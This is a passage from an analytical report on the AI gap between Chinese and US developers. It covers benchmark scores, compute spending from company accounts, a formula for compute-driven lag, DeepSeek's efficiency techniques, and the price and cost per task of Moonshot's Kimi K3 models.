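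Zhang had left the industry, so he could speak more freely than the founders, but he had seen only part of it. He worked on mathematical proofs, in a team he described as partly there for publicity. The three-month figure for Google was a rumour, and what he knew of other Chinese companies came from friends. He had gone back to academic research because he found the company's work dull, so he may be inclined to think the industry is neglecting good ideas. He expected the leaders of newly listed companies like Zhipu to disagree that the gap was widening, though Zhipu's Tang had suggested in January that it might be.

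### What the scores can settle

Published scores, however, showed the gap narrowing in 2026. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models were 6% behind in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%.

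Of the evidence here, this comes closest to measurement, and it counts against any simple claim that the gap is widening. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 even topped a global ranking for agentic coding, where a model carries out programming work over many steps. In April, Zhang had said Chinese models were no use to him for that kind of work.

We can't use the scores to answer Tang, because they cover only released models, or to fully answer Zhang, who thinks Chinese developers optimize for the tests. A percentage gap also tends to shrink as a test gets easier for the models. If the leader scores 60 and the follower 50, the follower is 17% behind. Once they reach 95 and 92, the follower is 3% behind, even if it needs as many months as before to match the leader. The gap could also grow again. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility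 of a lag of up to nine months.

### Students, humility and fresh eyes

Lambert leads post-training work at the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, according to AI Proem's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*. He came back from his visits much more impressed than Zhang. In Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*, he calls the Chinese companies "perfect fast-followers" and partly credits their staff for this.

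Many of the core contributors he met were still students. He writes that OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer internships, and that people at Google worry that interns will be kept away from the important work. Interconnected describes Chinese internships of one or two years with full access to data and compute. Companies told Xu that experience in older kinds of AI was worth little in such a new field. Professors are happy to send their students because universities don't have enough chips, and the students can still publish papers.

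Xu, White and Lambert all describe young teams, and White puts the average age of the researchers he met at about 25. But they travelled in the same group and often sat in the same meetings, so their accounts are not fully independent. Their observations also can't show that employing students produces better models, and if it does, American companies could copy the practice by offering internships.

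The second advantage Lambert sees in Chinese labs is a willingness to do unglamorous work. A good model comes from many small improvements that have to fit together, so some researchers must accept that their own ideas won't be used. He thinks Chinese researchers accept this more readily. He has heard that American companies sometimes pay leading researchers to stop complaining when their ideas are left out, though he isn't sure that's true. His comparison therefore relies on what Chinese researchers told a visitor and on gossip about American researchers.

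People who work in China describe less harmony. Someone who said they worked at one of the companies Lambert visited replied under his article that tribalism between the companies was real, and that staff may just not have shown it to a guest. White heard about two teams at one company that worked on the same problem and hid their results from each other. If Zhang is right that managers are responsible for particular benchmarks, they have a reason to put their own scores ahead of the finished model.

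The hosts also had reason to impress their visitors. China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*, by another member of the group, warns that the hosts were doing their best to look good, and quotes an anonymous source in *The Beijing News* who called the exchange "a good opportunity" to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad. Lambert first attributed the researchers' reluctance to discuss AI's effects on society to humility, but later corrected his article to say that they had grown up in a system that discourages such debate.

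The advantage most closely tied to starting late is freedom from old habits. Within a few years, the field's main interest moved from scaling up one kind of model to reinforcement learning and then to agents. Lambert argues that newcomers adapt faster because they have no earlier phase to unlearn, and one Chinese scientist he met felt strongly that this was a strength. Economists similarly see pioneers as slow to change. But newcomers form habits too, so a company keeps this advantage only if it continues to recruit beginners and listen to them.

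Some better evidence suggests that late starters can move fast. Lambert, quoted by Willison (2025), wrote that some Chinese companies began building their own general models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many took six months to roughly match the best open-weight models. That is much faster than starting from nothing. But the parameters of those models, many of which come from other Chinese companies, can be downloaded, and their methods are often published. The six-month figure is therefore weak evidence of how long it takes to match a closed American model.

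Lambert's term "fast-follower" also implies a limit, since the skills he praises suit problems that somebody has already solved. Some research leaders he met wanted a more adventurous culture, but others doubted that it could come soon, because schools and incentives would have to change first. The employee who replied to him wasn't convinced that engineering culture alone would produce superintelligence.

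White says more Chinese graduates of American universities are going home, and more of the strongest students never leave China. He gives no figures, so this is an impression from a week of meetings. If he's right, this would help Chinese developers whether they were behind US developers or ahead of them.

### Are many labs stronger than a few leaders?

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, argues that China's strength is the number of companies building competitive models. It has dozens, while three companies lead in the US, so China could still compete if one or two of its companies failed. Different Chinese companies could each beat the Americans at something, as ByteDance has in video.

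Gul points to companies that seemed to appear suddenly. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0, trained entirely on Chinese chips, in June 2026 and reached OpenRouter's top three within the month. These figures measure use in one marketplace, where price matters a lot, and don't show that the models are the best. Gul dates Meituan's entry to the release of LongCat 2.0, but Lambert had already listed the company among the rising developers in November 2025.

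The rest of the argument is inference. Having many developers helps most if they try different things and learn from each other's results. They do learn from each other, as White found when company after company had adopted GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning method. But they may not try very different things, if Yao is right about safe problems. Zhang agreed with Chang that Chinese companies were so intent on catching up that they pursued one approach and ignored others.

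They are also short of compute. Everyone Lambert met wanted more Nvidia chips, and Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* (2026), by another member of the group, concludes that compute shortages are holding Chinese AI back. Spreading scarce chips among many companies makes the largest models even harder to train. If ten companies have 10,000 chips each, none can run a training job that needs 50,000, even though they have 100,000 in total.

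In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of Shanghai's main AI conference in July, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) describe consolidation among Chinese AI developers as well advanced. They report that the exhibition featured more than 100 models a year earlier and far fewer this time. China would lose some of the variety Gul values, but each remaining company could get more chips.

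## A twentieth of the compute: how much does being later explain?

In May 2026 Liang described DeepSeek as two years behind the Americans with a twentieth of their compute. Building a model of a given standard takes less compute every year, so a developer that finishes later should need less even if its engineers are only as good as its rivals', though people tend to hear Liang's remark as a claim about skill. How much of the difference this explains depends on how fast methods improve, which nobody knows well, and on which measure of compute Liang was comparing.

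### What the companies spend

Outsiders used to guess at Chinese developers' budgets. Then MiniMax and Zhipu listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish accounts, which Epoch AI set beside press reports of Anthropic's finances (in millions of dollars):

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Zhipu, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Compute for research and development (R&D) | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
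| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| All expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Anthropic spent about 22 times as much on R&D compute as MiniMax and 11 times as much as Zhipu, assuming MiniMax and Zhipu each kept up their rate of spending for a full year. Anthropic's figures are the least certain because they rely on projections that leaked shortly before the year ended.

According to the accounts, R&D took 79% of MiniMax's compute spending and 95% of Zhipu's, compared with 60% at Anthropic. Lin Junyang's remark that meeting delivery commitments used up the vast majority of his side's compute therefore can't have been true of these two companies. MiniMax spent this much on R&D even though it had an average of 27.6 million users a month over the same nine months, according to its listing document, of whom fewer than 2 million paid. Alibaba may well be different because it has a cloud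 business. Anthropic's total compute was about 18 times Zhipu's, but its R&D compute was only 11 times Zhipu's.

DeepSeek appears to have far fewer chips than the leading US developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The ranges are wide, and Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million. Liang said DeepSeek had about 20,000 H-series chips. Even if each one matches an H100, that is a sixtieth of Anthropic's total and less than an eightieth of OpenAI's.

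DeepSeek is short of chips even by Chinese standards. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, expects the five largest US developers to average about ten times the compute of their five Chinese counterparts at the end of 2026. A tenth of the US average at the end of 2025 was already about 120,000 chips, six times DeepSeek's stock. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the compute advantage of the US as a whole over China at nine to one, and the writer Dan Wang puts it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

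These sums grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill for July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion, more than DeepSeek raised in its June funding round.

### The run that cost less than $6 million

DeepSeek's best-known cost figure, $5.58 million, comes from its technical report on V3, the model it released in December 2024. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which DeepSeek priced at $2 an hour. The figure covers only chip rental for the final training run. It leaves out salaries, earlier research and experiments, and the later training that turned V3 into R1.

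In September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency alleged another omission, saying that training on American models' outputs had let DeepSeek understate its costs (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*). China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless. Even if the agencies are right, $5.6 million could still be an accurate price for the final run, and the missing expense would be one that American companies had paid.

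Companies that disclosed more than DeepSeek give a sense of how much it left out. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated the computation used to train each model that MiniMax and Zhipu had released, converted it to dollars at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, and divided the result by the R&D compute spending in the companies' accounts. Final runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Zhipu. The share at OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%. If DeepSeek's share fell in that range, a $5.6 million run would imply total R&D compute spending of $25 million to $58 million.

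The same numbers show how misleading it is to compare one company's spending on final runs with another's total. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute, including some $480 million on final runs. MiniMax spent $141 million over its own twelve months, including about $32 million on final runs. OpenAI therefore outspent MiniMax 35 to 1 on R&D compute and 15 to 1 on final runs. Comparing MiniMax's final runs with OpenAI's total R&D compute gives 157 to 1, about ten times the ratio for final runs alone, and makes MiniMax look much more frugal than it is.

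Denain and Wu also used the shares to test whether latecomers skip failed experiments. If they do, final runs should take up a larger share of their spending. MiniMax's share is larger than OpenAI's, but Zhipu's is about the same, within the error of the estimates. Roughly two fifths of MiniMax's final training went into a single video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, or somewhat more if some of its research spending was also for video. The shares therefore give very little evidence that latecomers skip failed experiments.

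### What a year's delay is worth

Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor *g* each year. A follower that is *L* years behind, and exactly as skilled as the leader, then needs

leader's compute ÷ g^L.

With *g* = 3, a follower one year behind needs a third of the compute and a follower two years behind needs a ninth. If DeepSeek does the same job with a twentieth of the compute, a one-year lag leaves a factor of about 6.7 (20 ÷ 3) unexplained, and a two-year lag leaves about 2.2 (20 ÷ 9).

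The value of 3 comes from an estimate based on language models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training. Some people still think it is about right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects several estimates of 3 to 4, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's guess of 4. But newer estimates are much higher. One Epoch AI researcher's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Scher (2025) got 16 or 60 from the same data, depending on how he averaged it, and expected about 20 for the following year. As of August 2026, *The Closing Window* (2026) gave the range in the literature as "3× to 60×".

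This is what each value leaves of a twentyfold saving:

| *g* | Half a year behind | One year behind | Two years behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 13 | 9.1 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 12 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 60 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 0.006 |

A number below 1 means that the follower used more compute than the leader would need to build the same model today. With *g* = 10 and a lag of two years, DeepSeek would be a fifth as efficient as the Americans. Whether skill explains any of DeepSeek's compute saving therefore depends on *g*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that published estimates of *g* still differed by an order of magnitude in October.

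The highest values are the wrong ones to use here, even if Scher measured them correctly. He tracked how fast the minimum compute used to reach each level of capability fell over time. The models that set those minimums include DeepSeek's own, as well as models that learned from stronger ones, so using this rate to explain DeepSeek's saving is partly circular. The relevant rate is how fast the leader's own compute needs would have fallen, which is probably lower.

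Epoch AI gives an example of how easily a difference between developers can be mistaken for progress over time. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. If a month of progress explained that fivefold reduction, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, in a year, which is obviously far faster than actual progress. OpenAI was better at training models than xAI, or at least used its compute better.

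The low estimates have the opposite problem because they mostly leave out improvements in post-training, which has been the most active part of the field since reasoning models arrived.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives another reason to think that waiting saves less for DeepSeek than for a richer company. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older and newer designs at small scale and found that most of the past decade's gains came from a couple of changes that help more as a developer's compute grows. At the smallest scales, ten years of progress could cut the compute needed by as little as a factor of 20. At 10^23 operations, still far less than the leaders use to train their largest models, the estimated reduction is about a factor of 2.2 a year, the top row of the table. That estimate relies on extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, so it deserves no more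 trust than the other rows.

Epoch AI also suspects that much of what is called algorithmic progress is really better data. A follower can read about a better algorithm, but waiting doesn't get it the leader's data, so it has to buy or make its own, or train on the leader's outputs.

For developers of equal skill, the most defensible estimate seems to be that a one-year delay cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3 to 10. On that estimate, DeepSeek is still two to seven times more efficient than the delay alone would explain.

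### A twentieth of what?

So far the calculation has assumed that DeepSeek used a twentieth of the compute the Americans had used *when they reached the same level*. Liang may well have meant a twentieth of what they have now, and that changes the answer a great deal, because the Americans had much less compute a year or two ago. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million a year after that, so its compute roughly quadrupled each year.

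If the leader's compute quadruples every year, a company with a twentieth of today's American compute has a fifth of what the leader had a year ago. With *g* = 3, it needs a third of that year-old compute to match the model the leader built with it. A one-year lag therefore leaves a factor of 1.7 unexplained, down from 6.7 when growth in the leader's compute is ignored. With a two-year lag, DeepSeek comes out about a seventh as efficient as the Americans.

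It may be more useful to turn the question around and ask how far behind a follower *should* be, given its compute, if it were no better and no worse than the leader. Capability depends roughly on compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute grows by a factor *h* each year and efficiency by *g*, the product grows by *g* × *h*. A follower with the same methods and 1/*R* of the compute is behind by however long the product takes to grow *R*-fold:

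L = log R ÷ log (g × h).

With *h* = 4, this gives the following lags in months.

| Leader's compute relative to follower's (*R*) | *g* = 3 | *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 11 | 7 |
| 20 | 14 | 10 |
| 60 | 20 | 13 |

Wang puts the American compute advantage at seven to one and the Chinese lag at six to nine months. The formula gives the same lag for that ratio. For DeepSeek, with perhaps a sixtieth of Anthropic's chips, it gives 13 to 20 months, and Liang's own estimates were mostly between one and two years. The inputs are crude, so the close fit is surely partly luck. Still, it means that Chinese developers need only be about as efficient as the Americans to be where they are.

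DeepSeek did somewhat better than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that the follower learns every new method as soon as the leader does, but OpenAI doesn't publish its methods. DeepSeek had also trained its existing models with fewer than 20,000 chips, because most of those chips had arrived only a month or two before Liang spoke.

R1 is the best single case for real efficiency. Epoch AI puts its training compute at about 4 × 10^24 operations, against a speculative 4 × 10^25 for o1, the OpenAI model it roughly matched. R1 came out some four months after OpenAI first previewed o1, which explains a 1.4-fold saving if *g* = 3 and a 2.2-fold saving if *g* = 10. That leaves a factor of five to seven. The remainder is smaller if OpenAI had finished o1 well before announcing it, as it probably had, and the estimate for o1 could easily be wrong by a factor of several. But the error would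 have to be quite large to account for the whole difference.

A factor of five between companies wouldn't be extraordinary either. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens and Fischl-Lanzoni (2026) found that some developers of smaller models were up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others. That figure includes the benefits of good data and stronger "teacher" models as well as clever engineering. Across all the models they studied, differences between companies explained 14% to 18% of the variation in performance, and growth in compute mattered far more.

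### Can a developer with little compute draw level?

Competing at the frontier is harder than matching the leader a year late. Epoch AI concluded that a company with a tenth of the compute probably couldn't compete there. Copying can't put such a company ahead, so it would have to invent faster than its rivals.

Epoch AI doubts that it can, partly because of talent. American developers pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living, and the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Past inventions also support this doubt, since OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern language models, the scaling laws that predict how performance improves with compute, and reasoning models.

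The evidence on pay is better than the evidence on inventions, because a list of past breakthroughs favours whoever was working in the field at the time. Liang founded DeepSeek only in 2023, after Americans had worked out language models and scaling laws.

On copying, Epoch AI cites research on other industries, which found that when other companies working on similar technology raise their R&D by 10%, a company's own market value rises by 2% to 3%. That benefit is real but hardly enough to cancel a tenfold disadvantage, and Epoch AI admits that market value isn't compute. Copies also tend to be worse than the original. The academic imitation of AlphaFold 2 mentioned in the first section used about half the compute and scored 80% on a test where the original scored 90%.

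Rich companies also copy their competitors. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic rebuilt OpenAI's reasoning method within about two weeks of its announcement. If that's true, one of the leading developers was also the fastest to copy the method.

Epoch AI thinks learning from a rival's model is the only route that favours the poorer company. It guesses that this shrinks a tenfold gap severalfold but does not close it.

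Epoch AI is pessimistic about Chinese developers catching up, which fits the lag formula, in which a constant compute gap produces a constant lag. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the overall compute gap has stayed about the same, and that this is why the capability gap has too. The gap could widen soon because American developers are building much larger data centres and can run more copies of better models to speed up their own research, an effect the formula leaves out.

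### Where the savings come from

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are **sparse mixture-of-experts** models. An ordinary "dense" model uses all of its parameters to process every token. In a sparse model, much of each layer is divided into small blocks called experts, and a routing network picks a few of them for each token. V3 and R1 have 671 billion parameters but activate only 37 billion per token, so each token takes about an eighteenth of the arithmetic that a dense model of that size would need. The true saving is smaller, because the dense model would be more capable and the chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory. Routing is also hard to get right. If the router keeps picking the same experts, the chips that hold them fall behind while others sit idle, and the neglected experts learn little. DeepSeek dealt with this by continually adjusting the router to send more tokens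 to underused experts.

**Compressed attention.** A language model generates each token by drawing on the earlier ones, through a process called attention. It stores a set of numbers for every earlier token, which takes a lot of memory in a long document. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA) reduces this by storing a short compressed code for each token. DeepSeek later reduced the computation too. In its sparse attention, a quick scoring step picks the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, and the main attention step uses only those. At the end of a 128,000-token document, that is about a sixtieth of the earlier tokens, although the scoring step still has to process all of them. Moonshot instead mixes ordinary attention with layers that carry forward only a fixed-size summary.

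**Low-precision numbers.** Developers have usually trained models with 16-bit numbers. An 8-bit number takes half the memory, and chips process it faster. Denain and Wu assume about 1.5 times faster for the Nvidia chips that Chinese developers used. But an 8-bit format covers a narrow range, so scaling a batch of numbers down to fit one huge value can round the smallest values to zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small blocks, so that a huge value affected only its own block, and kept the steps most sensitive to rounding at higher precision.

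### After publication

DeepSeek published all of this, and Chinese rivals have used it. Zhipu adopted the sparse attention, according to Chan, an analyst who gave written testimony to a US House committee. Some of it was originally American, since Google researchers were training large mixture-of-experts language models years before DeepSeek existed.

American developers no longer publish their designs, so it is hard to tell whether they use DeepSeek's versions. Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst, told Osmonbekov that Chinese developers had cut attention's calculations by an order of magnitude because they lacked compute, while American developers "initially" used more compute on an inefficient technique. His use of "initially" suggests that the American developers have since stopped doing this.

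The lag formula gives a rough estimate of how much a new method helps before rivals adopt it. If DeepSeek halves the compute it needs and US developers don't, its lag shrinks by two or three months, then grows back once they adopt the method. To keep its lag half a year shorter than the formula predicts, DeepSeek would always need methods three to six times as compute-efficient as its rivals' methods, so it would have to invent new ones as fast as rivals adopted the old ones.

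Rivals can be slow to adopt published methods, though. DeepSeek described its 8-bit training in December 2024. Among the models in Denain and Wu's sample that MiniMax and Zhipu released over roughly the following year, the developers reported 8-bit training for only one, MiniMax-M2. Both companies had good reason to save compute and could read DeepSeek's report in their own language. Getting 8-bit training to work evidently takes more than reading about it, and this know-how may protect DeepSeek for longer than secrecy would. But DeepSeek's engineers hold that know-how, and Liang told his investors that losing them was the greatest risk the company faced.

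## Kimi K3: price, quality and adoption compared with US models

Compute savings matter to customers only if they lead to a better or cheaper model. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, is a good test of whether they do. Two months earlier, Liang had told DeepSeek's investors that Chinese models had an advantage in cost and product. Moonshot presented K3 as close to the best American models in quality and much cheaper.

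### Third place in July

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost three times as many as Moonshot's previous models. Gordon (2026), in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, reports that K3 was consistently among the world's top three models on Moonshot's own benchmarks, and that Arena, which ranks models by people's preferences, put it first. The Arena result probably covered only front-end work (the visible part of websites and apps), since *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes a preliminary ranking in which K3 came first in six of seven kinds of front-end work.

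Independent tests mostly supported Moonshot's claims. Artificial Analysis (2026), which runs its own tests, gave K3 57 points on its Intelligence Index, a combination of nine tests. K3 came third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and about level with Claude Opus 4.8. Only Fable 5 scored higher than K3 on a private test of long office projects, where a model reads thousands of files and produces spreadsheets and presentations, though K3's presentation was weaker than its analysis (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3*, 2026).

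K3 improved less on reliability. In a test of factual knowledge, it answered 46% of questions correctly, up from 33% for its predecessor, K2.6. The test's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. K3 scored 18, so it must have answered about 28% wrongly, compared with about 27% for K2.6. When K3 didn't answer correctly, it was therefore more likely than K2.6 to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

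Kimi K3 lost third place on the index within days, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which went to the top, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026). Some commentators think American developers keep finished models in reserve so they can respond to releases like K3. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, says no public evidence confirms this.

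### K3.1 Pro and a change of test

On 23 October Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, compared with 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. The figure for Astra looks fair, since Artificial Analysis had measured 56% in September. On the Intelligence Index, K3.1 Pro scored 55, second to Opus 5.5. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, wrote that no open-weight model had ever scored so highly against the frontier. Moonshot hadn't yet released the weights, but had promised them by 4 November. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, covered allegations about paid influencers at the launch, so enthusiasm on social media is poor evidence of quality.

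Four days after the launch, Artificial Analysis switched to version 5 of its index. The new version added two tests, replaced or upgraded three and dropped three. Tests with private questions or answers now made up 60% of the score.

| Model | Score, version 4.3 | Score, version 5 | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 65 | $8 / $40 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 | $4 / $20 |
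| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 57 | $10 / $50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 55 | $2 / $10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 53 | 50 | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 | $2 / $10 |
| GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | – | 32 | – |

The gap between K3.1 Pro and the leader grew from 3 points to 12 without any change to K3.1 Pro. Anthropic's Fable 5.2, released in November, then widened the gap to 19 points. Artificial Analysis ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, also from November, second. Google has released newer Gemini 4 models than Argon, most recently Neon.

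The fall might mean that Moonshot had tuned its model to public tests, as Zhang Chi said large Chinese companies do. Tuning can't be the whole explanation, because K3 had done very well on the private office test, which is still in the index. The new version also gives more weight to multi-step coding and scientific work, where K3.1 Pro may just be weaker, and Gemini 4 Argon lost points too.

The coding results fit the second explanation fairly well. A quarter of the new index is agentic coding, mostly from FrontierCode 2.0, a private set of 132 tasks from real open-source projects. A model gets credit only if the project's maintainers would accept its change, and a single serious fault means a score of zero. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro scored 25.5%, almost the same as Gemini 4 Argon's 25.7%, while DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 28%. Anthropic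 reported 49.1% for Fable 5.2 in November. On Terminal-Bench, Moonshot's coding agent was close to Anthropic's and ahead of OpenAI's, but on the stricter FrontierCode it was level with one of Google's and scored about half as high as Anthropic's newest. Gradient Flow's *China’s AI Strengths Are Real. So Are the Structural Drags Behind Them* describes the American advantage in coding agents as large and not closing, which on these scores is true of Anthropic but not of every American developer.

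Even among the American models, rankings vary from test to test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first overall but did badly at software engineering.

### Three percent, twelve points or three months

The 6% gap for June and the 3% gap that China Daily reported in October are both Bloomberg Intelligence figures. Bloomberg Intelligence attributed the drop to DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September. On version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, an October update of that model scored 32 against the leader's 58, a gap of 45%.

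The same article also cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7% in March. Stanford and Bloomberg Intelligence very likely used different tests, because otherwise the gap would have more than tripled by May, when Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9%, and then closed again by October. Bloomberg Intelligence's commentary for June, as reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, refers to LiveBench, a public ranking.

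Percentage gaps also depend on the scale. Many rankings use Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one side wins. On one of Artificial Analysis' tests of professional work, K3 had a rating of 1668 and Fable 5 had 1760. This 92-point difference means that Fable 5 should win about 63% of direct comparisons. Expressed as a percentage, the gap is 5%, but that figure is arbitrary, because adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it to 3% without changing the predictions.

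On a nearly solved test, a small gap in scores can hide a large gap in mistakes. Suppose the leader gets 97% of questions right and the follower 94%. The follower is 3% behind, but it fails twice as often. If a job takes 20 steps, each as hard as one of those questions, and any mistake ruins it, then

leader: 0.97^20 = 54% of jobs done

follower: 0.94^20 = 29% of jobs done.

Real agents can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the difference is usually smaller than this. But it helps explain why the gap looks much wider on agentic tests than on question-and-answer ones. Tests need replacing when they become too easy to separate the best models, which is why Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, in September.

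Measuring the lag in months avoids the problem of scale. In the October article, Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University estimated it at two to three months, down from two to three years before DeepSeek's breakthrough. K3's lag behind GPT-5.5 was roughly in line with his estimate. GPT-5.5 was the leading American model on 30 April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), and K3 roughly matched it on the index 11 weeks later. GPT-5.5 had come out before that date, so the lag was somewhat more than 11 weeks.

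That was the lag in July, on an index that Artificial Analysis later replaced because it wanted harder and more realistic tasks. According to Gordon, Dario Amodei of Anthropic hadn't expected a Chinese model to come as close as K3 did for at least another six months. But three months later, K3.1 Pro was still behind every leading American model on version 5. Chinese developers seem to be a few months behind on traditional test questions and further behind on long tasks, where the evidence is newer and more limited.

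### What a task costs

At launch, K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol, slightly ahead of it on the index, cost $5 and $30. From list prices, a customer would expect to save 40% to 50% with K3.

K3 is wordy, however. It produced 132 million output tokens on the index's tests, about twice the median for other models. The output alone cost

132 million × $15 per million = $1,980,

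and Taboga gives the total, including input, as $2,437. The same tests cost $3,443 with Sol. Even if OpenAI had charged nothing for input, that sum would have bought only 115 million output tokens, so Sol must have used fewer tokens than K3. The customer's saving is therefore 29%.

K3's cost advantage shrinks further when the calculation gives long, difficult tasks the weight they have in the index. Artificial Analysis put the weighted cost per task at $0.94 for K3 and $1.04 for Sol, a saving of about 10%.

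Those figures are per attempt, so failed attempts raise the cost of each completed task. If Sol completes 60% of the tasks it attempts, each completed task costs $1.73. If K3 completes 50%, each costs $1.88, which makes K3 more expensive even though its list price is half of Sol's. K3 would need to complete at least 54% to match Sol's cost, not counting the time someone spends finding out that an attempt failed.

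On the long office projects, K3 cost an average of $10.57 per task, more than Opus 4.8, although Opus 4.8's tokens cost two thirds more. K3 wrote about 120,000 tokens per task, which cost only $1.80, so nearly all of the remaining $8.77 must have been spent on reading. An agent works in turns, and the model rereads the files and its own earlier work at each turn. K3 took 83 turns on average, compared with 67 for Fable 5 and 50 for Sol. Moonshot gives a 90% discount on text the model has already processed, but the discounted charges still accumulate over 83 turns. K3 also took 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5.

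K3 wasn't cheap, but its rating on these projects was 196 points above Opus 4.8's, enough to win about three quarters of comparisons between the two.

List prices can mislead in the same way when both companies are American. Fable 5.2's tokens cost a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra's, but Fable 5.2 used five times as many output tokens on version 5 of the index. As a result, it cost $26.54 per task (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2*), compared with $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra*).

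K3.1 Pro is certainly much cheaper than Fable 5.2, but their costs per task come from different versions of the test and don't show by how much. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives $2.11 for the Chinese model, about a twelfth of Fable 5.2's $26.54. The $2.11 comes from version 4.3, which had easier tasks. Astra cost $3.26 per task in September and $6.24 on version 5, so the change of test accounts for a good part of the gap between K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.2.

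Other Chinese models are cheap. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.04 per task in July, less than a twentieth of K3's cost, though it scored 13 points lower. No American model near the frontier is nearly as cheap for work that such a model can do reliably.

### Why Moonshot charges what it does

Changes in Moonshot's discount over 2026 help show whether its prices reflected low costs, thin margins or the threat of other companies hosting the same model. The comparison below weights input and output prices three to one, as *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) does for the January figures.

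| 2026 | Moonshot model | OpenAI model | Moonshot's price as a share of OpenAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Kimi K2.5, $1.20 | GPT-5.2, $4.81 | 25% |
| July | Kimi K3, $6.00 | GPT-5.6 Sol, $11.25 | 53% |
| October | Kimi K3.1 Pro, $4.00 | GPT-6.1 Sol, $4.00 | 100% |

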